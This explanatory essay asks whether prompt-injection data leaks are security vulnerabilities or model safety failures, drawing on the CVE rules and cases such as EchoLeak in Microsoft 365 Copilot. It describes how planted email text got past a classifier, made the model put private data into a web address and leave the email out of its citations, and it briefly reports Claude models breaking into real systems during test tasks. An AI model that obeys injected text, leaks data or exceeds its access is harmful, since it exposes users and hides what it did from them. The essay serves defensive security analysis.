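# Prompt injection and data leaks in AI products: security flaw or model safety failure?

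## How does hidden text in a document become a data leak?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. An attacker puts instructions in text the software will later read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. If the software can also open the user's private messages and send data outside, the instructions can make it send those messages to the attacker. Security researchers call this data exfiltration.

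An AI product has two parts. The model is a neural network that reads text and produces either more text or a request to use a tool. The application is everything around the model, including the developer's standing prompts, the connectors to mailboxes and file stores, the permissions, the network rules and the window that displays the answer. Vendors and researchers disagree on whether a leak is a security vulnerability in the product or the model's failure to behave safely. The events that lead to a leak involve both parts.

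The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Kai Greshake and colleagues described the variant that matters most for data leaks, in which the hostile text is in content that the product retrieves. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat and on applications they had written for the purpose. By 2025, OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, ranked prompt injection first in its list of risks to language-model applications.

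### One stream of text

Before a language model answers, the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the request concerns into a single input made of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes the whole problem to this joining, because models cannot reliably rank instructions by source. Microsoft gives an everyday example in an account of its own defences. A user asks for a summary of a web page, and the application appends the page's text to the request. If the page contains a sentence phrased as a command, the model may act on it, and the same is true of a plain text file. The user may never see the sentence, because it can be white on a white background or consist of characters that do not print.

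In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection may not. A developer can send a database its query and its data separately, and the database engine will then never run the data as a command. A model has no such separation because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, without an inherent distinction between instructions and data. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy of classical security, a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges for them.

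Chat models receive text inside role tags that label it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train the models to treat tool output as information only. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how strongly these tags affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. When they then relabelled real user messages as tool output, the classifiers still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's, so the model internally represented text that sounded like a user's as user text even when it was tagged as tool output.

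Actual leaks tracked the same measure. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. Only the command's framing varied. Ye and colleagues ran these classifiers on four open models of moderate size, so applying their findings about the internal mechanism to the largest commercial systems is an extrapolation.

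An instruction's position affects whether a model follows it, as does its style. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, and scored almost 1.9 million replies across all their experiments. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the same instructions were in separate messages, that fell to 23 to 63%. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, an operator's policy at the start of the conversation was less effective in the system message than as labelled text in a user message, in every configuration they tried. None of the instructions was an attack, so these figures don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. But an attacker chooses the wording of a planted instruction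 and has some influence over its position. The user may also get no warning, since the models flagged or hedged the conflict in fewer than 3% of replies, by a keyword count.

### Who attacks and who is harmed

Three attacks use this mechanism or a similar one, and people often use their names interchangeably. The attacks differ in who writes the hostile text and who it harms.

| Attack | Who attacks | Who usually bears the harm |
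|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, through content that the product reads for somebody else | The user, or the user's employer |
| Direct prompt injection | The user, by typing into the product | The company that runs the application |
| Jailbreak | The user, against the model's content rules | Usually nobody outside that session, unless the user puts the output to harmful use |

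Willison (2024) argued for distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, whereas a jailbreak attacks the safety filters inside the model. But OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking under prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Willison worries that developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to give out a napalm recipe will conclude that it embarrasses the model vendor but isn't their problem.

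An indirect injection can also do harm without leaking anything. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the CV, and the recruiter gets a worse shortlist.

### The four links of a leak

Data leaks only when hostile text enters the model's input, the model follows it, private data is within reach, and some channel can carry that data out. Three of these conditions make up Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He treats the fourth, the model's readiness to follow instructions from any source, as the underlying problem that makes the combination lethal. Removing any one condition stops the leak, but different parties control them.

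The attacker writes the hostile text and often needs only the victim's email address to deliver it. The application's maker decides what the product retrieves, and the organisation that deploys it can sometimes restrict this further. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a new rule that stops Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, from using mail from outside the organisation. With the rule on, Copilot could not find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The rule also excludes a good deal of useful information from customers and partners. It is in preview, with general release due in late January 2027, and itelio's *Microsoft Purview* carries Microsoft's notice that it is off by default.

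Whether the model follows the hidden text depends first on the company that trained it, which may not be the company selling the product. The product's maker can add warnings to the system prompt, mark untrusted passages, or run a detector over incoming text. Microsoft calls these probabilistic defences because they make an attack less likely but can't guarantee to prevent it.

Assistants of this type generally work with the user's own access rights, so how much an injected instruction could find depends on which rights the employer grants and which other accounts the user connects.

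The application's maker controls most of the routes by which data can leave. The most common route is an image. A browser fetches an image as soon as an answer displays it, so if the model writes private data into the image's address, the request delivers that data to whoever runs the server. A link does the same if the user clicks it, and a tool that can post to a public code repository can leak data without a browser. Willison lists cases against more than a dozen products since April 2023 and observes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took. That fix doesn't protect users who assemble their own set of tools, because no single vendor oversees the combination.

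Customers also cannot always see the data leave. In the 2025 ShadowLeak case, hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search an inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from the service's own side, so an employer monitoring its staff's browsers and machines might have seen nothing.

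### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the case with the fullest public record. The start-up Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and disclosed it that June. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Aim's head of research, Ravia, described the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Reddy and Gujral later wrote an academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), from public material without reproducing the attack.

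Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant passages from their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history and passing them to a language model, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may then retrieve that email.

Aim designed the email so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Search systems like Copilot's commonly turn each passage into a point in a numerical space and fetch the points nearest to the question. A short email occupies one point, so it will match few questions. Aim therefore wrote a long email that the system would split into pieces, began each piece with a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions under every topic. Ravia concedes that Microsoft has not published how Copilot's retrieval works, so Aim was assuming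 it works this way, but in Aim's tests questions on various topics did bring up the email.

"Zero-click" here means that the employee never has to open the email. In Ravia's account, nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question, but the question can be unrelated to the email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) instead describes Copilot as scanning a user's emails in the background.

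The first safeguard to fail was a classifier that Microsoft had put in front of the model to catch injected instructions. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. The classifier was part of the application, but it was also a trained system and failed as trained systems do, on phrasing unlike the attacks it had learned to recognise. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples.

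Once past the classifier, the text instructed GPT-4 to put the most sensitive information available into a web address, and GPT-4 did so. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an instruction from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He regards it as the core of the attack, and it is the only step that took place entirely inside the model. Neither his account nor the case study describes any safeguard at that step, and everything that could still have stopped the leak was in the application.

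The next safeguard was a filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers. It recognised links in the usual notation, with the address right beside the link's text, but missed links that used a label to refer to an address elsewhere in the document. With such a link, the attack worked if the employee clicked it. The filter also missed images written this way. They would have let the attack work without a click, but another application safeguard blocked them. Copilot's web page gave the browser a list of approved domains, known as a content security policy, and the browser refused to load images from anywhere else.

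Aim looked for a way to send data out through the approved domains, many of which were Microsoft's own. A SharePoint service on the list would fetch an outside address on request, but only if the victim had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser made a permitted request to Microsoft, whose server passed it on to the attacker with the private data inside the address. This step relied on a familiar kind of web flaw, a trusted service that relays requests to arbitrary addresses, and no language model was at fault in it.

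Copilot also normally cites the documents behind an answer, which might have led a suspicious employee back to the email. But the attacker had written in the email that, for compliance reasons, the recipient should never refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the citations. The citation feature was part of the application, but it relied on the model to report its sources accurately, and the attacker was already steering the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have noticed at most something like a broken image. The attacker could have obtained anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

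Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the five months the fix took were on the "(very) high side", partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them. Reddy and Gujral date the completed repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* lists the product as an exclusively hosted service and classifies the flaw as an injection weakness. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, knew of no exploitation and published the notice only for transparency.

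Exactly what changed is less clear, because Microsoft's statement to Goldman mentioned product updates and additional defensive measures without listing them. Reddy and Gujral credit Microsoft with stripping label-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and add that the patches "reportedly" gave customers ways to keep external messages out of Copilot. Those are changes to the application, and none of these accounts mentions any change to GPT-4. Gruss thought a lasting solution could come from either models that better separate instructions from data or mandatory controls around the models.

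Aim Security contradicted itself on whether customers could have protected themselves. In its Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, it told readers they could configure Copilot to ignore external email. Ravia wrote in an article that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Microsoft presented the external-email rule as a new capability in 2026, which fits Ravia's version better.

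Real attacks of this kind predate EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first and earlier attacks largely theoretical. Willison's list goes back two years before it. In *Trust No AI* (2024), Johann Rehberger describes an earlier attack on Copilot itself, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak was new because it needed no click. Another attack followed after EchoLeak was fixed. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a chain in Copilot that again combined an injection with ordinary web flaws and needed one click. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists it under the type "Security Vulnerability".

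When a vendor labels such a report "security", a response team repairs the product and may publish an advisory and pay the finder. Reports labelled "safety" typically go to the people who train and evaluate the model, as examples of behaviour to improve, and often lead to neither a patch nor a public notice.

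## Is such a leak a security vulnerability or a model safety failure by definition?

A leak that an outsider causes by planting text in an email is a security vulnerability by the definition behind the security industry's standard catalogue of flaws. It is usually a model safety failure too, because "security vulnerability" refers to a weakness in a product and what an attacker can do with it, while "model safety failure" refers to how a model behaved. Much of the argument is about whether the defect is in the model or in the application around it, which neither term specifies.

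### The CVE Program's definition

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs that catalogue, in which EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) decide what goes into it, and many of them are vendors deciding about their own products. The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. Section 4.1 defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition then adds a second formulation, a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".

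The semicolon leaves it unclear whether the second definition restates the first or widens it. Both readings give the same result for an attack that steals private mail, but they differ in some harder cases. Neither definition requires a faulty line of code, and "behaviours" can count. A separate rule forbids CNAs from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that the technology is AI.

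Most of the rules that refine the definition are recommendations. Under rule 4.1.2, a behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and the examples of impact include an increase in an attacker's access. Under rule 4.1.1, CNAs should agree if a product's supplier finds that a vulnerability exists. Section 4.1 has no matching rule for when the supplier finds no vulnerability, although a supplier that is its own CNA normally gets to decide first. CNAs that can't reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning an identifier.

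### Four cases

A leak caused by a stranger's email meets every part of the definition. The attack increases the stranger's access from sending mail to the victim to reading the victim's mail. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists a precedent from before EchoLeak became public. CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from the software-development platform GitLab.

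**A user jailbreaks their own session.** The user gets the model to write something its content rules forbid, but gains no access to anyone's data and disrupts nobody's service. Rule 4.1.2 therefore suggests that this is not a vulnerability. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) counter in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that the guardrail is a property the system is supposed to have, so breaking it is a security failure even if the forbidden answer is too naive to be dangerous. They think studying guardrails in this abstract way is good preparation for more powerful models.

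Under the CVE rules, that argument works only if a content rule is a security policy. The more natural reading is that security policies govern who may access or change data and what actions they may take, while content rules govern what a model may write. Willison made a similar point in an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, calling it a common mistake to confuse moderation with security. But if the application gives the model data or tools that the user isn't entitled to use, the same persuasion can expose someone else's records, and the attack then has a security impact.

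**Someone extracts the system prompt.** The outcome depends on what is in the prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Qi and colleagues list system prompts among the confidential parts of an AI system because the prompts can embody costly work or contain private examples. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 to REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, because logged-in users could make its chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions. According to the record, reproduced in CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the loss of confidentiality is low and the revealed text would help an attacker write further injections. OWASP's 2026 list of risks has a category for "hidden context exposure", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

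Leaking a prompt that contains a password or an access token is a much clearer case of a security vulnerability, since anyone who reads it gains the access those credentials give. But if the developer has already published the prompt, extracting it has no security impact.

**A model leaks data with no attacker involved.** Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a client a project summary, and it also attaches a confidential salary file. The CVE definition covers weaknesses that an attacker *can* exploit, whether or not anyone has, so an accident may still reveal a vulnerability. If an ordinary phrase in a document caused the mistake, an attacker could plant that phrase. But if the model misjudged a task it had permission to do, and no outsider could cause the mistake, the leak is a model safety failure. It would also count as a vulnerability only under a broad reading of the definition's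 second formula, on the ground that the model's behaviour allowed a breach of an implicit policy.

### The argument for security

The argument for treating the stranger's email as a security matter is that an adversary caused the leak, confidential information reached someone who had no right to it, and this broke a policy the user was entitled to rely on.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), by computer scientists at Ohio State University, distinguishes safety from security solely by whether an adversary is involved. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

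Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short value computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to check that it matches. This detects noise but doesn't stop Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum for it. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that Eve doesn't have. Lin and colleagues treat prompt injection as an attack like Eve's, and therefore as a security problem. Johann Rehberger drew the same distinction after Anthropic had at first closed one of his reports as a model safety issue. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he wrote, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries."

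The EchoLeak email fits this description well, since random error would not produce a message so carefully shaped to get past Copilot's safeguards.

But classifying a leak by the attacker's intent doesn't identify its cause. Lin and colleagues say that poor alignment can leave an AI system too trusting, which they call a safety weakness that attackers can turn into a security risk. On their account, a leak through an injected instruction can be a security breach that exploits a safety flaw. So a vendor may be right that the model behaved unsafely but wrong to conclude that a report of the leak isn't about security.

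Qi and colleagues also distinguish safety from security by what each protects. Safety work aims to prevent a system from harming the world around it, while security work aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Under this distinction, a leak involves both, because the attacker subverts the assistant and the user is then harmed. Qi and colleagues treat the presence of an adversary as a separate dimension, with a grey area for people who feed a chatbot hostile input out of curiosity or for fun.

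The terms "AI safety" and "AI security" have no settled meanings that a vendor can appeal to. According to Qi and colleagues, some researchers count attacks on models as part of AI safety, while others treat safety as part of AI security. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries. In one 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of the five referred to AI security. A vendor that calls a reported leak a "safety issue" may therefore mean something quite different from what the researcher who reported it understands.

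The premise about confidentiality holds even though, in a sense, the assistant only did things it was allowed to do. The user had connected the mailbox, and the product had permission to read it, display images and fetch pages. But confidentiality concerns who receives the information, and the user's permission to the assistant gave the attacker no right to the mail. Qi and colleagues list users' conversations with AI systems among the things that confidentiality covers. Their example is another of Rehberger's findings, an indirect injection that made Amazon's Q assistant produce a link that sent the chat history to an attacker if the user clicked it.

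Few vendors have a written policy that a stranger must not be able to read a customer's mail by sending the customer a message, but the CVE definition doesn't require one because it covers implicit policies. A vendor might still answer that its help pages warned of the risk. If the leak depends on a default setting, such as network access being switched on, the rules on defaults apply. CNAs should count defaults as vulnerabilities if they lead to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour (4.1.3.2) or allow direct exploitation (4.1.3.3). They may exclude defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known (4.1.3.4). One paragraph in a help page might meet the documentation requirement, but it would hardly make the risk widely known. People expect an assistant to read incoming mail, but many would be surprised that it can follow instructions in that mail.

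Under rule 4.1.3.5, CNAs should not treat a well-documented or commonly understood change to settings by an authorised user as a vulnerability. Someone who connects a private mailbox, a web browser and a public code repository to one assistant may therefore create a leak that does not count as a vulnerability in any vendor's product.

In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, security practitioner Daniel Miessler (2025) argues that an application is built to meet goals, such as serving its user, and that the model is only one of its components. He compares the application to the Pope, whose mission takes him into crowds. Being close to thousands of people is a vulnerability even if the Pope accepts it as part of the job, and he could in principle appear as a hologram or send a double instead. Similarly, an application might meet its goals through a design that exposes its user less.

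This fits the CVE definition, which covers weaknesses in a *product*. A customer who buys an email assistant buys both the model and the software around it, so a weakness in either is a weakness in the product. Miessler's answer to people who call proximity mere "operational exposure" is less convincing on the question of definition. He says that treating the exposure as a vulnerability keeps engineers looking for alternatives, such as signed instructions or separation in hardware. That is a good reason to keep working on the problem, but it doesn't show that exposure alone meets the CVE standard, which also requires a security impact.

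### The argument for model safety

By contrast, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes susceptibility to adversarial input as an inherent statistical property of models, like bias or the memorising of training data. NVIDIA says CVE identifiers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". On this view, nobody can point to the faulty part of a model that follows a planted instruction, and another company's model might follow it too.

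Qi and colleagues explain why a low failure rate is less reassuring when there is an adversary. In their example, a fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may occur every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that trigger it. Safety engineers can usually estimate how often accidents happen and try to reduce the average harm over the inputs they expect, while security engineers try to limit the largest harm an adversary can cause.

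A weakness can be exploitable even if attacks on it rarely succeed, because an attacker can keep trying. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the least effective framing of a planted command succeeded 2% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 emails at that rate would be 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Real attempts against one product are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same defence may stop all of them.

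A leak can be a vulnerability even if no patch exists. The CVE rules use "independently fixable" as a test of whether two problems are separate vulnerabilities (4.1.9), and CNAs, the organisations that assign CVE identifiers, should assign them whether or not a fix exists. A leak can also be a vulnerability when the model works as designed. Under rule 4.1.13, changes over time, including changes in attitudes, can create new types of vulnerability. One of the rule's examples is a product that used a plain-text protocol, which sends data unencrypted. The protocol works as its designers intended, but it became a vulnerability when people stopped accepting that others on the network could read the traffic.

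### Is injection only the delivery route?

Joseph Thacker, who finds flaws for bug bounties, has a narrower objection. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that injection is usually the means of delivering an attack, and that the real flaw is what the application lets the model do afterwards. He puts this at about 95% of cases, which is his estimate and not a count. He imagines an assistant that summarises a user's email and describes three ways in which a planted message could make it leak the summary:

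- The assistant leaks the summary through an image's address. The application should load images only from a short list of trusted sites, or ask the user first.
- The assistant emails the summary to the attacker. The application should require the user's approval for outgoing mail.
- The assistant requests a web page with the summary in the address. The application should forbid web requests, require approval, or allow only addresses that the user supplied.

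All three attacks start with nearly the same message, but blocking the images doesn't stop the attack that uses the email tool. Thacker complains that some bug bounty programmes reject such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. The CVE rules support his complaint, since problems that can be fixed independently should count as separate vulnerabilities. If somebody found a way to make models reliably ignore planted instructions, that one fix would stop all three attacks, and it would make more sense to treat them as one vulnerability.

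Miessler's essay, a reply to Thacker, illustrates the delivery view with a hose that carries poisoned water into a garden. The hose is the delivery mechanism, the poison is the attack, and the plants' susceptibility to poison is the vulnerability. Miessler objects that nobody talks this way about SQL injection. The industry classifies it as a vulnerability in its own right because the database treats a user's data as part of the query's structure, and he sees the same flaw in a model that treats an email as an instruction.

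Thacker and Miessler disagree less about data leaks than the titles suggest. Thacker would call the leak a vulnerability and name it after the route the data took, while Miessler would also count the model's confusion as a vulnerability. Neither would treat the leak as a model safety failure and leave the application unchanged. Thacker also warns that telling the model in the system prompt to ignore commands in content helps, but attackers can usually get past this.

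Thacker makes an exception for an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write text into the logs may cause it to ignore a real intrusion. The harm is a wrong judgement, so there is no outgoing channel to block, and having a person check every alert would defeat the product's purpose. Thacker accepts that in this case the injection itself is the vulnerability, and that better model training is part of the limited remedy available. Leaks of private data differ because the data has to leave by some route, which software can restrict.

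### If retraining is the remedy

Another argument for the safety label is that developers train models to resist injection, just as they train them not to give dangerous advice. Some research on injection also uses the language of safety. *ReasAlign* (2026) classifies defences inside the model as improvements to its "safety alignment", and contrasts them with separate detectors that stop the user's task whenever they flag a possible attack.

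Retraining a model can help. *SecPO* (2026) reports a training method that held the most successful of three adaptive attacks (attacks tailored to the defence they face) to a 13.3% success rate. The comparable figure for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model trained to resist injection, was 94.0%. But *SecPO* presents this as a gain in security, so researchers who retrain models for the same purpose don't agree on what to call the problem.

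How a leak is fixed is a poor guide to whether it is a security vulnerability or a model safety failure. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) treats freedom from control by injected instructions as part of safety, but concludes that training cannot provide it because the model's input lacks information needed for the decision. It proposes enforcement at the point where the software carries out an action. A vendor could therefore accept the safety label in this sense and still have to change its application.

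Models also overreach without an attacker steering them. In incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models pursued their test tasks recklessly and broke into real systems. Such incidents are a good reason to limit what an assistant can send, because the limit works whether the cause is an attack or a mistake. But they don't affect how to classify a leak that an attacker caused. If a software fault loses data by accident and also lets a thief take it, the theft is still a security matter.

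### Getting past a filter

Rule 4.1.6 gives the safety side some support. Under it, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" or exploit mitigation as a vulnerability. For example, a virus scanner's failure to detect a new virus would not count, because every scanner misses some and assigning an identifier to each miss would help nobody. The rule has exceptions, including a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in its implementation.

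A classifier that looks for injected instructions is a form of imperfect detection, so under rule 4.1.6, Aim Security's bypass of Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak should not count as a vulnerability on its own. The exception for ineffective techniques could apply to a crude filter that blocks known phrases, since David C warns that there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. But Microsoft's classifier was a trained system, and one successful bypass does not show that it was fundamentally ineffective.

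The filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers, by contrast, seems to have had a specific implementation fault. It missed links whose address appears elsewhere in the document, even though the notation Copilot used allows a limited number of ways to write a link and a programmer can list them all. Rule 4.1.6 doesn't apply to the Teams service that passed a browser's request on to an outside address, because that service wasn't a detection technique.

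The rule also doesn't excuse flaws in the product behind the filter. If Microsoft had never installed the classifier, the email would still have made Copilot send private data out, and the leak would still have met the definition. Even if a vendor described the model's own training as an imperfect mitigation, and so treated every successful injection as merely a bypass, it would still have to explain why the product sends private email to a stranger when that mitigation fails.

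The rule does settle how to classify reports that show only a bypass. If a researcher shows that a detector missed a hostile sentence, but no data moved and no unauthorised action followed, rules 4.1.2 and 4.1.6 both point to "not a vulnerability". Miessler concedes that bug hunters burden the teams that sort reports by submitting injections without showing what an attacker could do with them, and he agrees that a bounty programme should expect a demonstrated attack and impact.

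### NVIDIA's position: the application has the flaw

Several specialists accept that this is a security problem but disagree about which part of the product to blame. NVIDIA blames the application, or the framework that loads and runs the model. It sorts proposed CVEs for models into three kinds: flaws in the surrounding software, supply-chain tampering, and statistical behaviours of the model, which it does not consider vulnerabilities.

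NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before assigning an identifier to a model: did the model fail at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it? It expects both answers to be no in almost every case. It makes an exception for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because the corrupted file is a distinct object that people can track and replace.

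NVIDIA draws a comparison with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses carefully chosen queries to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed the queries on. NVIDIA's examples are mostly of people querying a model directly, but the same reasoning applies to planted emails. The vulnerability would then be in the product that let an outsider's text reach the model and let the model's output reach the outside world.

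The CVE Program appears to be moving in a similar direction. CVE Board minutes describe a working group's draft AI playbook, which covers prompt injection and stresses that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The question predates today's chatbots. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used thought experiments to explore what CVE identifiers for machine learning flaws might achieve. They thought the identifiers could at least introduce machine learning researchers to the practical side of security.

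CVE-2026-136267, a record from November 2026, supports NVIDIA's conclusion but weakens one of the reasons for it. It concerns Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted environment for programming with AI agents, where crafted content that an agent repeated back to the user could run commands in the user's environment. According to the record, this happened with five particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. So the choice of model mattered, whereas NVIDIA treats susceptibility as common to models in general. Amazon nevertheless assigned the flaw to Kiro Web, described it as a failure to sanitise content, and addressed it without customers having to do anything.

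The database comparison is the weaker part of NVIDIA's argument, because models have no equivalent of the reliable fix for SQL injection. For this reason, *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting AI agents while they run, calls prompt injection an intrinsic vulnerability of language models that every application inherits. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, likewise lists it under "AI model vulnerabilities", alongside jailbreaks. The CVE rules do cover shared components that nobody can use securely, but it is debatable whether models qualify.

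NVIDIA also paraphrases the CVE definition as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, leaving out the part about security policies. That makes it easier to exclude models. Still, NVIDIA's position does not justify a vendor closing a leak report because "the model did it". By NVIDIA's reasoning, the vendor of an email assistant should look for the vulnerability in the assistant.

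### The confused deputy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar practical conclusion from a different starting point. David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" refers to an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the story with some details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and let it write to any file there, because it recorded statistics about its own use in one of them. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

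Hardy asks who is to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't help much, because there were other sensitive files and there would be more. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for which task. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output has to supply a capability for the destination file, so a user without permission to use the billing file can't send output there.

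An email assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has its user's authority over the mailbox, and it takes direction from text that may come from anyone. An attacker, like Hardy's user, only has to supply the text, because the assistant already has the access. The objection that the assistant had valid permission throughout fails because the compiler also had valid permission, and the billing file was still not safe.

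David C adds "inherently" because the comparison doesn't extend to the remedy. Programmers could change the compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but he doubts that anyone can fully do the same for a model. He recommends assuming that an attacker can direct the model and designing the application so that the attacker would gain little. He finds one proposal attractive, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. He says a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

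David C still calls prompt injection a class of application vulnerability, so he and Miessler agree on the label. They disagree about the comparison with SQL injection. Miessler uses it to argue that prompt injection deserves the same classification, but David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages developers to expect the same kind of fix. Miessler concedes that point in his notes, where he calls prompt injection a much worse problem than SQL injection.

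### CWE-1427

A CVE record identifies a particular flaw in a particular product, while an entry in its companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes a general type of mistake. The entry closest to prompt injection is CWE-1427, which the catalogue lists under command injection. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives.

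That wording fits direct injection better than the stranger's email, whose author is neither the user nor the developer. Under the entry's guidance, people who classify flaws should check that the problem really is a failure to neutralise input while building the prompt. If the main concern is that the product used a third-party source it should not have trusted, as may happen in indirect injection, the root cause might be a different weakness. The guidance includes the same caution about jailbreaking.

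The fuller CWE entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, uses "prompt injection" to name the attack, "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses", which is close to Thacker's view. The entry also calls the consequences "entirely contextual". A model that can only write text might produce a racial slur, while the same weakness in a model connected to a code interpreter might let an attacker run programs. We can't tell from an entry for a type of mistake how serious a particular leak is, or even whether there is one.

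CWE-1427 likewise covers both the model and the application. The weakness may come from the application's architecture, implementation or configuration, from the way a developer integrates the model, or from training that fails to account for malicious input. The suggested mitigations range from validating input before it reaches the prompt to training the model to disregard hostile text. The current version dates from 28 October 2026, when CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced release 5.0 of the catalogue with support for AI-specific stages of development.

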